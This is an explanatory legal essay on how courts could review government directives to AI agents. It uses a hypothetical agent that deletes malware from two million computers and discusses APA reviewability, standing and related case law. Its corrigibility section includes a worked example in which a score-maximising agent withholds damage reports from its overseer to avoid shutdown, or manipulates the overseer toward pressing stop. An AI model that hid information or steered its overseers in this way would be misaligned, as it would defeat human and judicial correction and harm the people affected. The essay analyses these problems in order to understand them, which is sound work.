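# Judicial review of directives issued to advanced AI systems

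## What is a directive to an AI system, and what does it mean for a court to review one?

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official act was lawful. If the act was unlawful, the court can usually undo it or forbid officials to repeat it. American courts review regulations, deportations, dam permits and military discharges in this way. Governments now also act by instructing AI systems, some of which can carry out an instruction by themselves, within minutes and on a very large scale. A directive is an instruction that tells an AI system what to do or not to do. A system's overseer is the person or body whose directives it follows by design. No court appears to have reviewed a directive as such, so any account of how review would work has to draw on related cases about ordinary agency decisions, automated benefits and police software.

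AI agents make this question pressing. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent can act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. It works in a loop: it chooses a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. For a court, the tools matter as much as the competence, because an agent's mistaken step can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

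### Four levels of directive

Suppose a federal agency responsible for computer security finds malicious software on two million privately owned computers. The software is dormant, but the agency's analysts believe a foreign group will soon use it to attack hospitals and power companies. The agency has an AI agent that can run as thousands of copies at once, enter each computer through the security flaw that let the malware in, and delete the malware. Officials direct the agent to clean all two million machines in one night, before the foreign group notices. The deletion will do no harm on most machines, but on some the malware is embedded in the owner's files, and removing it will destroy data that has no other copy. The agency does not know how many machines are like this, and nobody has asked the owners.

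The directive in this story has several layers, and the sentence an official types is only one of them. The top layer is a policy on permitted uses, in which the head of the agency states that AI agents may alter private computers to remove hostile software. The policy does not start any operation by itself. Below it are the contract with the company that supplies the AI and the resulting configuration, which determines what tools the agent has and which of its usual refusals the supplier has switched off for this customer. (Terms like these led to the 2026 litigation between the AI company Anthropic and the US government.) Next is the standing instruction, which every copy of the agent reads before it starts work. It might direct the copies to delete this family of malware wherever they find it, even where the owner's files are entangled with it, and to do so without notifying the owner.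 The last layer is the single command to begin at eleven tonight.

A policy normally has a date, a signature and some stated reasons, and the agency may have published it, while a command may be a line in a chat window. The choice to go ahead where files are entangled, which causes people to lose their data, is made in a standing instruction, at a level between a policy and a command. An engineer may have drafted that instruction, possibly without any senior official reading it. An agent that divides its work among other agents also writes instructions, and those may have no human author.

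### Corrigible AI and whoever directs it

How much the wording of a directive matters depends on what the AI does when the directive is mistaken or unlawful. One influential line of research aims at systems that always leave the final decision to people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set at least four requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes ensuring that any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

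This is harder than it sounds, as an example with invented numbers shows. The malware agent scores 10 for an uninterrupted night and 4 for stopping when the official in charge presses a stop button. If the agent passes on incoming reports of lost data, there is an even chance that the official will press the button, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it withholds the reports, it loses one point of useful work on an uninterrupted night, but the chance of a press falls to one in ten. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so an agent that maximises its score will withhold them.

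Raising the reward for stopping to 20 creates the opposite problem. If the agent doesn't interfere, it can expect 15. If it gives up a point to alarm the official, the chance of a press rises to nine in ten and it can expect 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. In their simplest model, the two incentives cancel when the reward for stopping equals the reward for the best uninterrupted run, which is 10 here. But no scheme they examined met all their conditions, and they left the problem open.

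Judges cannot shut down an AI agent directly. A court order to stop the agent binds officials, so the order works only if they can stop the agent. If the agent withholds damage reports from its overseer, it also withholds them from the judge.

Max Harms, a researcher at the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2024 that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argued that any other goal, however benevolent, would give the system a reason to resist correction that interfered with that goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a later paper on the proposal, describes a system that would accept shutdown, modification or a change of goals without resistance, and would ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous steps. A malware agent of this design would pause at the first computer with entangled files, explain that the deletion could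 not be reversed, and delete the files only if the official told it to go ahead.

Harms accepts that his AI, if told to build a biological weapon, would check repeatedly that its overseer understood the consequences and then build it. He regards misuse as probably the greatest flaw of the approach. No one knows how far such a system could be built. Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed, neither benchmarks nor training runs, and he has since disowned the mathematical measure of corrigibility that he first proposed. The AI systems now on the market are not corrigible in this pure sense, since their makers train them to refuse some requests, though a supplier can relax the refusals for a particular customer.

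A perfectly corrigible AI would warn its overseer and ask questions, but it would never decide for itself that an act should not be done. Only the overseer's own knowledge, caution and respect for law, or someone with power over the overseer, could protect the two million owners. Perfect corrigibility would make a court's job easier in one respect, because the court could stop the AI by ordering the overseer to tell it to stop. But that order would help only if it came before the AI had finished, and in the malware case the court would have one night.

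### The people who could have refused

Officials have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall, ask for the order in writing or tell somebody outside. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes what happens when these people are replaced by "AI henchmen", agents with unlimited loyalty to one principal. It starts from a hypothetical in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse. The article also cites the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch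 officials". An AI agent has no innate fear of punishment, and no court can meaningfully punish it.

It is hard to say how strong the human check ever was. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses one does so at personal risk, so in doubtful cases most will obey. Subordinates also obstruct lawful orders simply because they dislike them. But even if everyone obeys, an operation that needs many people is slow and hard to hide. If technicians cleaned the two million computers one at a time, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 170 working years. In practice an agency would use a script, as it could have done long before AI agents existed, but somebody would still have to write it, somebody else would test it on sample machines and see the files disappear, and a lawyer would probably read a memorandum.

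A capable agent could reduce the number of people who must understand the plan to two or three. The supplier's staff and the engineers who keep the system running would still be involved, although they may not know what a given command is for. With fewer people in a position to refuse, O'Keefe and colleagues would restore some of that check by designing law-following AI, which refuses directives that would require it to break the law. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* present the idea as a safeguard that works before the law is broken, particularly for agents under government control.

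### What a reviewing court does

A court reviews whether an official act was lawful, not whether it was a good idea. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) explains that English judges ask whether the decision-maker followed a fair procedure, stayed within the legal limits of the power, and chose a response open to a reasonable decision-maker. In some cases, they also ask whether the act was proportionate.

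American judges ask broadly similar questions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute used to challenge most federal agency action. They ask whether the agency had the authority it claimed, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that it ignored relevant matters or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence. Whatever judges think of the malware operation itself, they must therefore let it stand if Congress authorised it and the agency reasoned properly, and strike it down if no statute allows the agency to enter private computers.

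Judges need not understand how the agent works to do this. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how courts have long supervised agencies that know far more than judges do. Courts check whether the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence in the record, and they insist on the agency's true reasons rather than justifications its lawyers thought of later. This method works much better for a policy with a memorandum behind it than for a standing instruction such as "go ahead where files are entangled", because there may be no record of why the instruction was given.

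English law adds a difficulty, which the malware case illustrates. When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, that official may not hand it to somebody else, and Sales warns that a power to delegate to a human being may not cover a machine. If the agency lets the agent decide for each computer whether the danger justifies destroying the owner's files, it may have delegated unlawfully. But if the agency decides in advance for all two million computers, it risks fettering its discretion, which means applying a rule so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case.

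The nearest decided cases are English, and Sales (2025) discusses two of them in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*. In *Johnson* (2020), claimants challenged the rules for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The rules counted all wages received within a monthly period so that awards could be calculated automatically. As a result, some claimants whose payday moved because of a weekend received two salaries in one period and lost much of their benefit. The government argued that it needed simple inputs to handle millions of awards, but the Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational. In *Bridges* (2020), a campaigner challenged police use of live facial recognition in South Wales. The Court of Appeal found that the legal framework gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force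 had not satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias.

*Bridges* is the closer case because the judges examined the policies that governed a learning system in use, and those policies correspond roughly to the upper levels of a directive. *Johnson* concerned simple automation without AI. Neither court read an instruction to a machine that would then choose its own steps.

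Both judgments came after people had already felt the effects, which is usual. Sometimes the law requires a judge's approval first, as when police need a search warrant to enter a house. A preliminary injunction, a court order that holds matters still while the case goes on, falls between the two. Sales objects to calling review a merely backward-looking remedy, because government lawyers read the judgments and adjust the next policy to them. That is plausible for an agency that cleans computers every month, though he states the effect partly as a hope. Changes to later policy do not help the owners whose machines the agent reached on the first night.

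If the challenger wins, the court can choose among several remedies. A declaration states the law without ordering anyone to do anything, on the understanding that officials will comply. Setting the act aside, which English lawyers call quashing, removes its legal force. The agency could then no longer rely on its policy or its standing instruction, but the lost files would not be recovered. An injunction commands or forbids conduct. If issued at ten in the evening, it could save every file, but by the next morning it could only prevent a second operation.

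English judges may also, with good reason, withhold a remedy from a challenger who has proved the act unlawful. Sales identifies several cases in which the public harm from undoing an act weighed against the challenger, and finds it difficult to name one in which a court granted relief while expecting chaos. An agency that could point to hospitals under threat would rely heavily on that argument.

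An owner whose only copy of a manuscript or a set of accounts is gone may have no practical remedy except damages, which are money for the loss. The APA allows suits only for relief "other than money damages", so the owner would have to find another law under which the government has agreed to pay.

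## Which directives could a court review at all?

If an owner sues over lost files, the government will argue that the directive is not the kind of act a court can review, even if the operation was unlawful. Government lawyers make this argument routinely, and it sometimes defeats people with strong cases. In the malware example, whether a court can review the directive could depend on a detail as small as who typed the command.

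### The agency, the President or the company

The agency is the easiest defendant to sue, because Congress waived the government's immunity from APA suits in 1976. If the head of the computer-security agency signs the policy and an agency official starts the AI agent, the agency has clearly acted.

A directive is harder to challenge in court if it comes from the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the state challenged census figures that had cost it a House seat, and the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. As Kovacs (2020) explains in *Constraining the Statutory President*, the APA therefore does not require him to give notice, consider comments and offer reasons that a court can check, as an agency must when it makes a decision that binds the public. He is exempt even when his only power to act comes from a statute.

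Two years later, the Court applied *Franklin* to the work agencies do before the President decides. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the challengers tried to stop the Secretary of Defense from carrying out the President's decision to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They said that the Secretary and an independent commission had violated the procedures Congress set for choosing which bases to close. The Court refused to review the claims because the Secretary and the commission had only made recommendations, and the final decision belonged to the President, whom the APA does not cover. An agency could exploit this by preparing the whole malware operation, including the standing instruction, and sending it to the President for a yes or no.

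*Dalton* has limits. Justice Harry Blackmun joined part of the opinion on the understanding that people could still sue when a President exceeded the power a statute gave him. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington read *Dalton* narrowly and struck down an executive order penalizing federal contractors for permanently replacing striking workers. The owners could therefore still argue that no statute lets anyone enter their computers, though they might be unable to argue that the President chose badly among the options a statute left him.

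The usual way to bring such a claim is to sue the officer who carries out the President's order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman directed his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued Sawyer, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised the seizure. Sawyer had to give the mills back. Justice Robert Jackson added that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. A judge in the malware case would probably also start by looking for a statute.

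Judges will still act against a presidential order by restraining the people who carry it out, as a recent dispute over AI shows. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies, in a social-media post, to "CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (Wiley Rein, 2026) reports that on 26 March a federal judge in California barred any enforcement of the President's post and a related one by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, and that on 3 April the government's purchasing agency announced it was restoring Anthropic's products. The government appealed. In a separate case under another statute, the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the military's designation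 of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The President's post told officials what to do about an AI system, so it was not itself an instruction to one.

In *Youngstown*, the steel mills' owners could challenge President Truman's seizure order in court because they could sue Charles Sawyer, the Commerce Secretary who carried it out. American courts have been very reluctant to issue orders against the President himself since *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), when the Supreme Court refused to stop Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts. If an AI agent took such an order directly from the President, the owners might have no cabinet secretary to sue. Someone would still run the servers or pay the supplier, and a court could perhaps order that person to cut the agent off. No case has tested this, and an engineer who keeps a data centre running is a less obvious defendant than an official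 who has seized a steel mill.

Judicial review does not apply to private developers, because the APA covers only agencies and the Constitution mostly restrains only government. If the company that built the agent sent it into two million computers on its own initiative, the computers' owners would rely on ordinary law, which might serve them better. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets some victims sue for damages, but it exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. Most of the directives a developer writes, such as which topics its chatbot will discuss, raise no public-law question.

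The mixed case, in which the supplier writes the standing instruction at the agency's request, is more likely than either extreme. The agency is still responsible for using the instruction. Someone challenging the instruction could hold the supplier to constitutional limits only by meeting the test in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), which normally treats a private decision as the government's only if officials coerced it or strongly encouraged it. English judges give more weight to what a body does. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, a private body without statutory powers, because the panel regulated company takeovers for the public. That principle might cover a developer that ran a benefits system for the state, but probably not one that writes general rules for a commercial product.

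### One instruction or a million prompts

Even when an agency is the defendant, the APA generally limits review to final agency action. The usual test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a government report that recommended keeping more water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The Supreme Court held that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, which excludes drafts and tentative views, and must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The report met both requirements because the agency that ran the reservoirs risked penalties for harming the fish if it ignored the report's conditions.

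Some of the four levels of the malware directive meet this test better than others. The policy on permitted uses is complete, but judges often tell challengers to wait until an agency applies a general policy to them, which for the owners would mean waiting until the night of the operation. The contract and the configuration affect the supplier's rights more clearly than the owners'. The command to begin at eleven is certainly final, and its informality need not matter. *When an Oral CRA Refusal Becomes a Reviewable Administrative Decision*, on the legal news site Mondaq, reports that a Canadian court in 2025 reviewed a tax official's spoken refusal to return money. The California judge in the Anthropic litigation treated a social-media post as final agency action.

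The standing instruction is the best target because, once it is written, the agency has decided what should happen where files are entangled with malware. Government lawyers would answer that it is an internal document addressed to the agency's own tool, so it has no legal consequences for anyone outside the agency. That argument is difficult to make after *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), in which the D.C. Circuit held that a guidance document was final because the agency treated it as binding in practice. An agent built to follow its standing instruction may be bound by it more tightly than any inspector is by a manual. The APA's definitions also help the owners, because "agency action" includes a "sanction", and "sanction" includes the destruction of property. This makes it difficult to argue that deleting someone's accounts has only practical effects.

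The action must also be discrete. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group complained that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires, since otherwise they would be supervising an agency's daily work. It had taken a similar view in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), where the challengers attacked a "land withdrawal review program" covering roughly 1,250 separate decisions. The Court said this was merely a name for the agency's continuing operations.

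The copies of the malware agent may send one another a million prompts in a night. An owner who challenged "the agency's use of AI agents" would face the objection in *Lujan*. If she could find the single prompt that led to her own computer, she would have something discrete to challenge, but a ruling on that prompt might not help the other owners. The standing instruction avoids both problems because it is one text that governs every machine. This gives an agency a reason, perhaps one it never notices, to avoid a settled instruction. If engineers revise the wording every hour in response to the agent's behavior, government lawyers can argue that no version was final and that the owners are challenging a whole operation.

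### Subjects that judges leave alone

The APA excludes from judicial review matters "committed to agency discretion by law". The Supreme Court explained this phrase in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after the Food and Drug Administration declined a request from prisoners facing lethal injection to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The Court held that judges cannot review a decision when the law gives them no meaningful standard to judge it by, and that they should presume an agency's refusal to enforce the law is unreviewable. It reasoned that an agency that refuses to act generally does not use its power against anyone's liberty or property.

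That reasoning favours the two million owners, because the agency did use its power against their property. It would hurt a hospital that asked the agency to send the agent into its network and was refused. It would also hurt people challenging many directives that tell an AI what not to do. If an agency used an agent to sort complaints and told it to drop every complaint below a certain value, each dropped complaint would look like an unreviewable refusal. But the Court left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties. Such a policy is usually hard to prove when human staff handle the work, because they may simply be busy, and a written instruction to an AI would be better evidence of it.

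The exclusion is wider in national security cases. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss any employee whenever he "shall deem" it advisable in the national interest, and the Supreme Court held that this wording gave courts no standard to apply to an APA claim. The Court still allowed the employee to argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims. If Congress let the head of the computer-security agency clean any machine whenever he deemed it advisable, owners could lose the ability to challenge the decision as poorly reasoned but still be able to challenge it as an unreasonable search or a taking of property.

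The APA also excludes from review "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory". Nobody has settled what "the field" means when the operator is in an office in Maryland and the computers are in Ohio. In *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule that let the military give troops in the Gulf unapproved drugs without their consent. The court noted that the soldier who sued was not asking it to examine commands in a combat zone. By that reasoning, a standing instruction drafted at headquarters should be easier to review than an officer's command to a drone during a battle, even if the same model receives both.

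Finally, American courts decline to answer "political questions", those the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The leading example on the use of force is *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010). In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners said the strike was a mistake and sued over the destruction and over statements officials made to justify it. The full appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it would have had to decide whether the attack was justified, though several judges would have dismissed it because the owners had no valid legal claim. Judges have also relied on the doctrine in suits over targeted killing.

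*El-Shifa* separates the wisdom of a military strike from the legal authority for one, and the Supreme Court stressed a similar distinction in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a dispute over how a passport should record a birth in Jerusalem. Whether a statute allows an agency to enter private computers in the United States is an ordinary legal question. A court would probably treat the case differently if the agent were attacking the foreign group's servers abroad and an owner there claimed that the agency had identified the wrong computer. Courts developed the political question doctrine for decisions by presidents and commanders, and they would have to consider whether it also covers an AI's choice of target.

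In Britain in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government barred staff at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, from belonging to ordinary trade unions. The instruction rested on the royal prerogative, the remaining powers of the Crown that do not come from statute. In the *GCHQ* case (1985), the House of Lords held that courts could review it because reviewability depends on a power's subject matter rather than its source. The unions still lost because the judges accepted evidence that consulting them first would have endangered national security. An English court would therefore be more likely to hear a case that an American court might decline because the order came from the President, though it would then probably defer to the government on security grounds if the government produced some evidence for them.

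*Privacy International* (2019) closely resembles the malware example. British intelligence agencies had been hacking computers under warrants that could cover a whole class of property, and a campaign group argued that each warrant had to be more specific. A specialist tribunal sided with the government. Parliament had provided that the tribunal's decisions could not be "questioned in any court", but the UK Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the High Court could still correct the tribunal's errors of law. In 2021 the High Court did so, ruling that the statute did not permit such general warrants. The case differs from the malware example in that human officers did the hacking and the courts were interpreting warrants and a statute. But the owners in the malware example would want the same question answered, namely whether one broad authorisation can cover intrusion into many people's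 computers.

### When no official made the choice

Suppose the standing instruction is only to "remove the malware and avoid unnecessary damage". One copy of the agent finds the malware mixed in with a folder of old text files, judges the folder worthless and deletes it. The folder held the owner's manuscript. The agency can then truthfully say that no official decided to destroy it.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax case, shows how far such an answer can go. A taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. A tax officer entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the officer did not read before it was sent. The letter said that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. The taxpayer showed the letter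 to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said that he still owed most of the interest.

The three judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, offered to settle the whole debt, but two of them held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. They said a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", and would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and would look like a decision to the outside world. The majority expected such mix-ups to be rare, which Kerr doubted. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid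 fails*, reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal.

*Pintarich* concerned a letter template, and the dispute was whether the tax office had already used its power to waive interest. The majority did not hold that automated acts escape review, and accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Its reasoning would also help the malware agency less than it seems to. The taxpayer lost because he needed a decision to rely on and there wasn't one. In the malware case the agency needs the decision, since an official who enters a private computer without validly using a legal power is a trespasser. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for people preparing Australian legislation, advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions itself. An Australian agency that blamed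 its AI agent would therefore raise the question of whether the agent had that authority. Australia has no general statute on automated decision-making, and Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) is an attempt to supply one.

Canadian judges have avoided the problem by treating the human officer as the decision-maker. Their cases concern Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to view applications and prepare reasons for refusing them. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces the rulings. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. The court found that a visa officer had made it and that the use of AI did not determine whether the decision was reasonable. Later applicants who objected to Chinook in general terms also lost. Torkin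 Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* reports that the court in *Pjetracaj* (2025) required "clear evidence" that the tool had made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons instead of the software. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Mehrara* (2024), it set aside another refusal because the officer had not addressed detailed evidence about a student's plans. These cases are modest precedents for AI agents, because the Canadian government says that Chinook is based on Excel and contains no AI, and because in each case a person was responsible for one refusal. In the malware case, one official would be responsible for what happened on two million machines. A Canadian court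 could still treat her as the decision-maker. It would then find that she had no reasons for deleting the manuscript, which might be enough for the owner to win.

English law may reach a similar result by attributing the agent's choices to the agency. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggests that an authority that adopts an automated system has in effect made its decisions in advance, so that "the will of the computer is the will of the authority". He adds that if officials cannot explain how the system works, courts may have to presume its decision was unlawful and require a human to decide again.

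An owner who challenged the instruction itself would face a stricter test in England. As Sales explains, the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges reviewing a policy should ask whether officials can operate it lawfully, or whether it will plainly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. Judged by its wording alone, "Avoid unnecessary damage" passes easily. But suppose the agency had tested the instruction on a thousand sample machines and the agent had wrongly deleted personal files on ten of them. At that rate, about 20,000 owners would lose files across two million machines. A court has to guess how human officials will read an instruction, but an agency can run an instruction to an AI on test machines beforehand and count the results.

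American law has less trouble with the missing decision because the APA refers to agency "action", so a court can review a deletion without finding a mental process behind it. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, contrasts Australian cases, which require a minister to apply his own mind to the arguments, with American ones, which require an agency to explain its choice. He worries that generative AI can now supply the explanation too. In the malware case, the agent could write a fluent justification for each deletion, including that of the manuscript, though no official had thought about any of them. The owner would do better to challenge the agency's decision to give the agent that discretion, because officials made that decision and can be asked what they knew about how the agent would interpret "unnecessary".

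## Who could bring the case, and how would they learn of the directive?

Even if the standing instruction is reviewable, a U.S. federal court can examine it only when someone entitled to sue brings a case, and the court will turn away people the instruction has not affected. In the malware example, the two million owners are the obvious challengers, but on the night of the operation none of them knows that the instruction exists.

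### What a challenger has to show

Lawyers call the right to sue "standing", and the usual test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A challenger must have an injury that is concrete, personal and actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling in the challenger's favour must be likely to remedy it. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that might harm protected species, and a conservation group challenged the government's decision that this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries. Two of the group's members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of endangered animals, and they hoped to return "some day". The Supreme Court held that this hope, without concrete plans, was not enough to show an imminent injury.

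An owner whose accounts were deleted has plainly suffered an injury. Owners whose files survived could probably rely on the intrusion itself, because courts have long treated unauthorised entry onto property as a wrong even when it does no damage. But a past injury does not entitle anyone to an order about the future. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a motorist unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court left him free to seek damages but refused him an injunction against choke holds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. An owner seeking an injunction would have to show that the agent was likely to return to her machine, which she might manage if the agency ran the operation every month.

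The owners would also find it harder to prove standing because the directive is addressed to a machine. Rusch's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Wilderness Society Challenge to ARA Regulations* reports that the Supreme Court has made standing substantially harder to prove when a rule neither requires nor forbids any action by the challenger. An instruction to an AI agent tells the agent what to do but does not change the owner's legal duties.

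### A tiny chance of a vast harm

Some directives endanger people who have nothing to do with the target. Suppose the malware agent spreads through a security flaw, and the agency's engineers believe there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will get into the equipment that runs power stations and shut it down across the country. That risk falls on everyone, including people who don't own a computer. The closest real dispute was over a physics experiment.

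In March 2008 two residents of Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva in which the European laboratory CERN collides subatomic particles. They alleged that the collisions might destroy the Earth by converting it into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, creating a small black hole that would swallow it, or setting off a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole. Their legal claim was that American agencies had helped to build the collider without first preparing the environmental impact statement that the National Environmental Policy Act requires for "major Federal actions".

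In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit without deciding whether the two men had standing. Judge Helen Gillmor found no major federal action because the United States had paid $531 million towards a machine costing $5.84 billion, about 9 per cent, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. She accepted that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought Congress had not passed the statute to let people conduct that debate in federal court.

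Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against him on all three parts of the *Lujan* test in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The court said that his fear of the collider was speculative, that the missing impact statement had not caused the danger because CERN alone controlled the machine, and that a judgment would change nothing because CERN was not a party to the case. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent.

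Only the finding about speculative fear would carry over to a dangerous AI directive, because an American agency that runs its own AI agent controls the risk, and a judge can order its officials to stop. Whether someone could sue would then depend on how likely the harm had to be.

Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought courts should not avoid that question. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), written before the appeal, he predicted that most judges would look for a procedural way to dismiss such a suit, and he listed artificially intelligent machines among the dangers that might lead to the next one. He found support for the opposite approach in a 1946 case in which a railway company feared that a Kentucky coal mine would bring the mountainside down on its track. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that a landslide would hit a passing train only by an unlikely coincidence. The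 appeals court reversed, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Taken literally, that principle would stop almost everything, so Johnson asked whether a cost-benefit calculation could do better. He started from Judge Richard Posner's estimate for a smaller accelerator on Long Island. Posner put its scientific benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of disaster at one in ten million a year for ten years, and the loss from human extinction at a discounted $500 trillion. The expected loss from extinction is then $500 million, which gives the experiment a net loss of $100 million. Johnson substituted guesses that were no less reasonable, $3 billion for the benefits and $180 trillion for extinction, and got a surplus of $1.1 billion. If the loss from extinction is infinite, any chance of disaster above zero, even one in a trillion,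 makes the expected loss infinite.

Johnson concluded that judges should examine the people who say the risk is small, since judges can assess people better than equations. They could ask how new the underlying theory was, how easily the calculations could contain a mistake, whether colleagues discouraged doubt, and who stood to gain. The physicists did poorly on these questions. In 1999 they had said that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. When new theory suggested that the collider could, they argued that the black holes would evaporate, and when another physicist questioned evaporation, they turned to observations of white dwarf stars. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the black-hole danger had ties to CERN. Johnson still thought a disaster very unlikely, and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

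His method suits AI fairly well. A judge who cannot tell how an agent works can still find out who tested it, whether the testers depended financially on the agency or the supplier, and how often the safety case had changed. The answers help the judge decide only how far to trust an assurance, not how much danger a court should tolerate. A challenger without standing cannot raise these questions at all.

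Other judges have accepted an increased risk of harm as an injury when evidence supported it. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court let conventional alfalfa growers challenge the release of a genetically engineered variety. Engineered seed fields already existed in all the main growing areas, bees carry pollen for at least two to ten miles, and the growers' farms were within that range. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the appeals court in Washington considered a rule allowing continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. It found that a lifetime skin cancer risk of about one in 200,000 was sufficient, because an environmental group with nearly half a million members could expect at least two of them to develop the disease.

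Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let an organisation base standing on the likelihood that some unidentified member among hundreds of thousands would be harmed. Mank (2011) examines how much of the pesticide ruling survived *Summers*. He had argued the year before that *Summers* rejected standing based on probability, and that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

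Under these rulings, the machine owners in the malware case would have a fairly strong claim to standing if they had the agency's own figures. If the agent wrongly deleted personal files on ten of a thousand test machines, each owner faced a one-in-a-hundred risk, which is 2,000 times the risk in the pesticide case. An individual owner whose machine was on the target list would not need to argue from membership numbers. People worried about the power stations would have only a one-in-a-million risk estimate to rely on and, under the reasoning in *Sancho*, probably could not bring a case.

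### Developers, states and members of Congress

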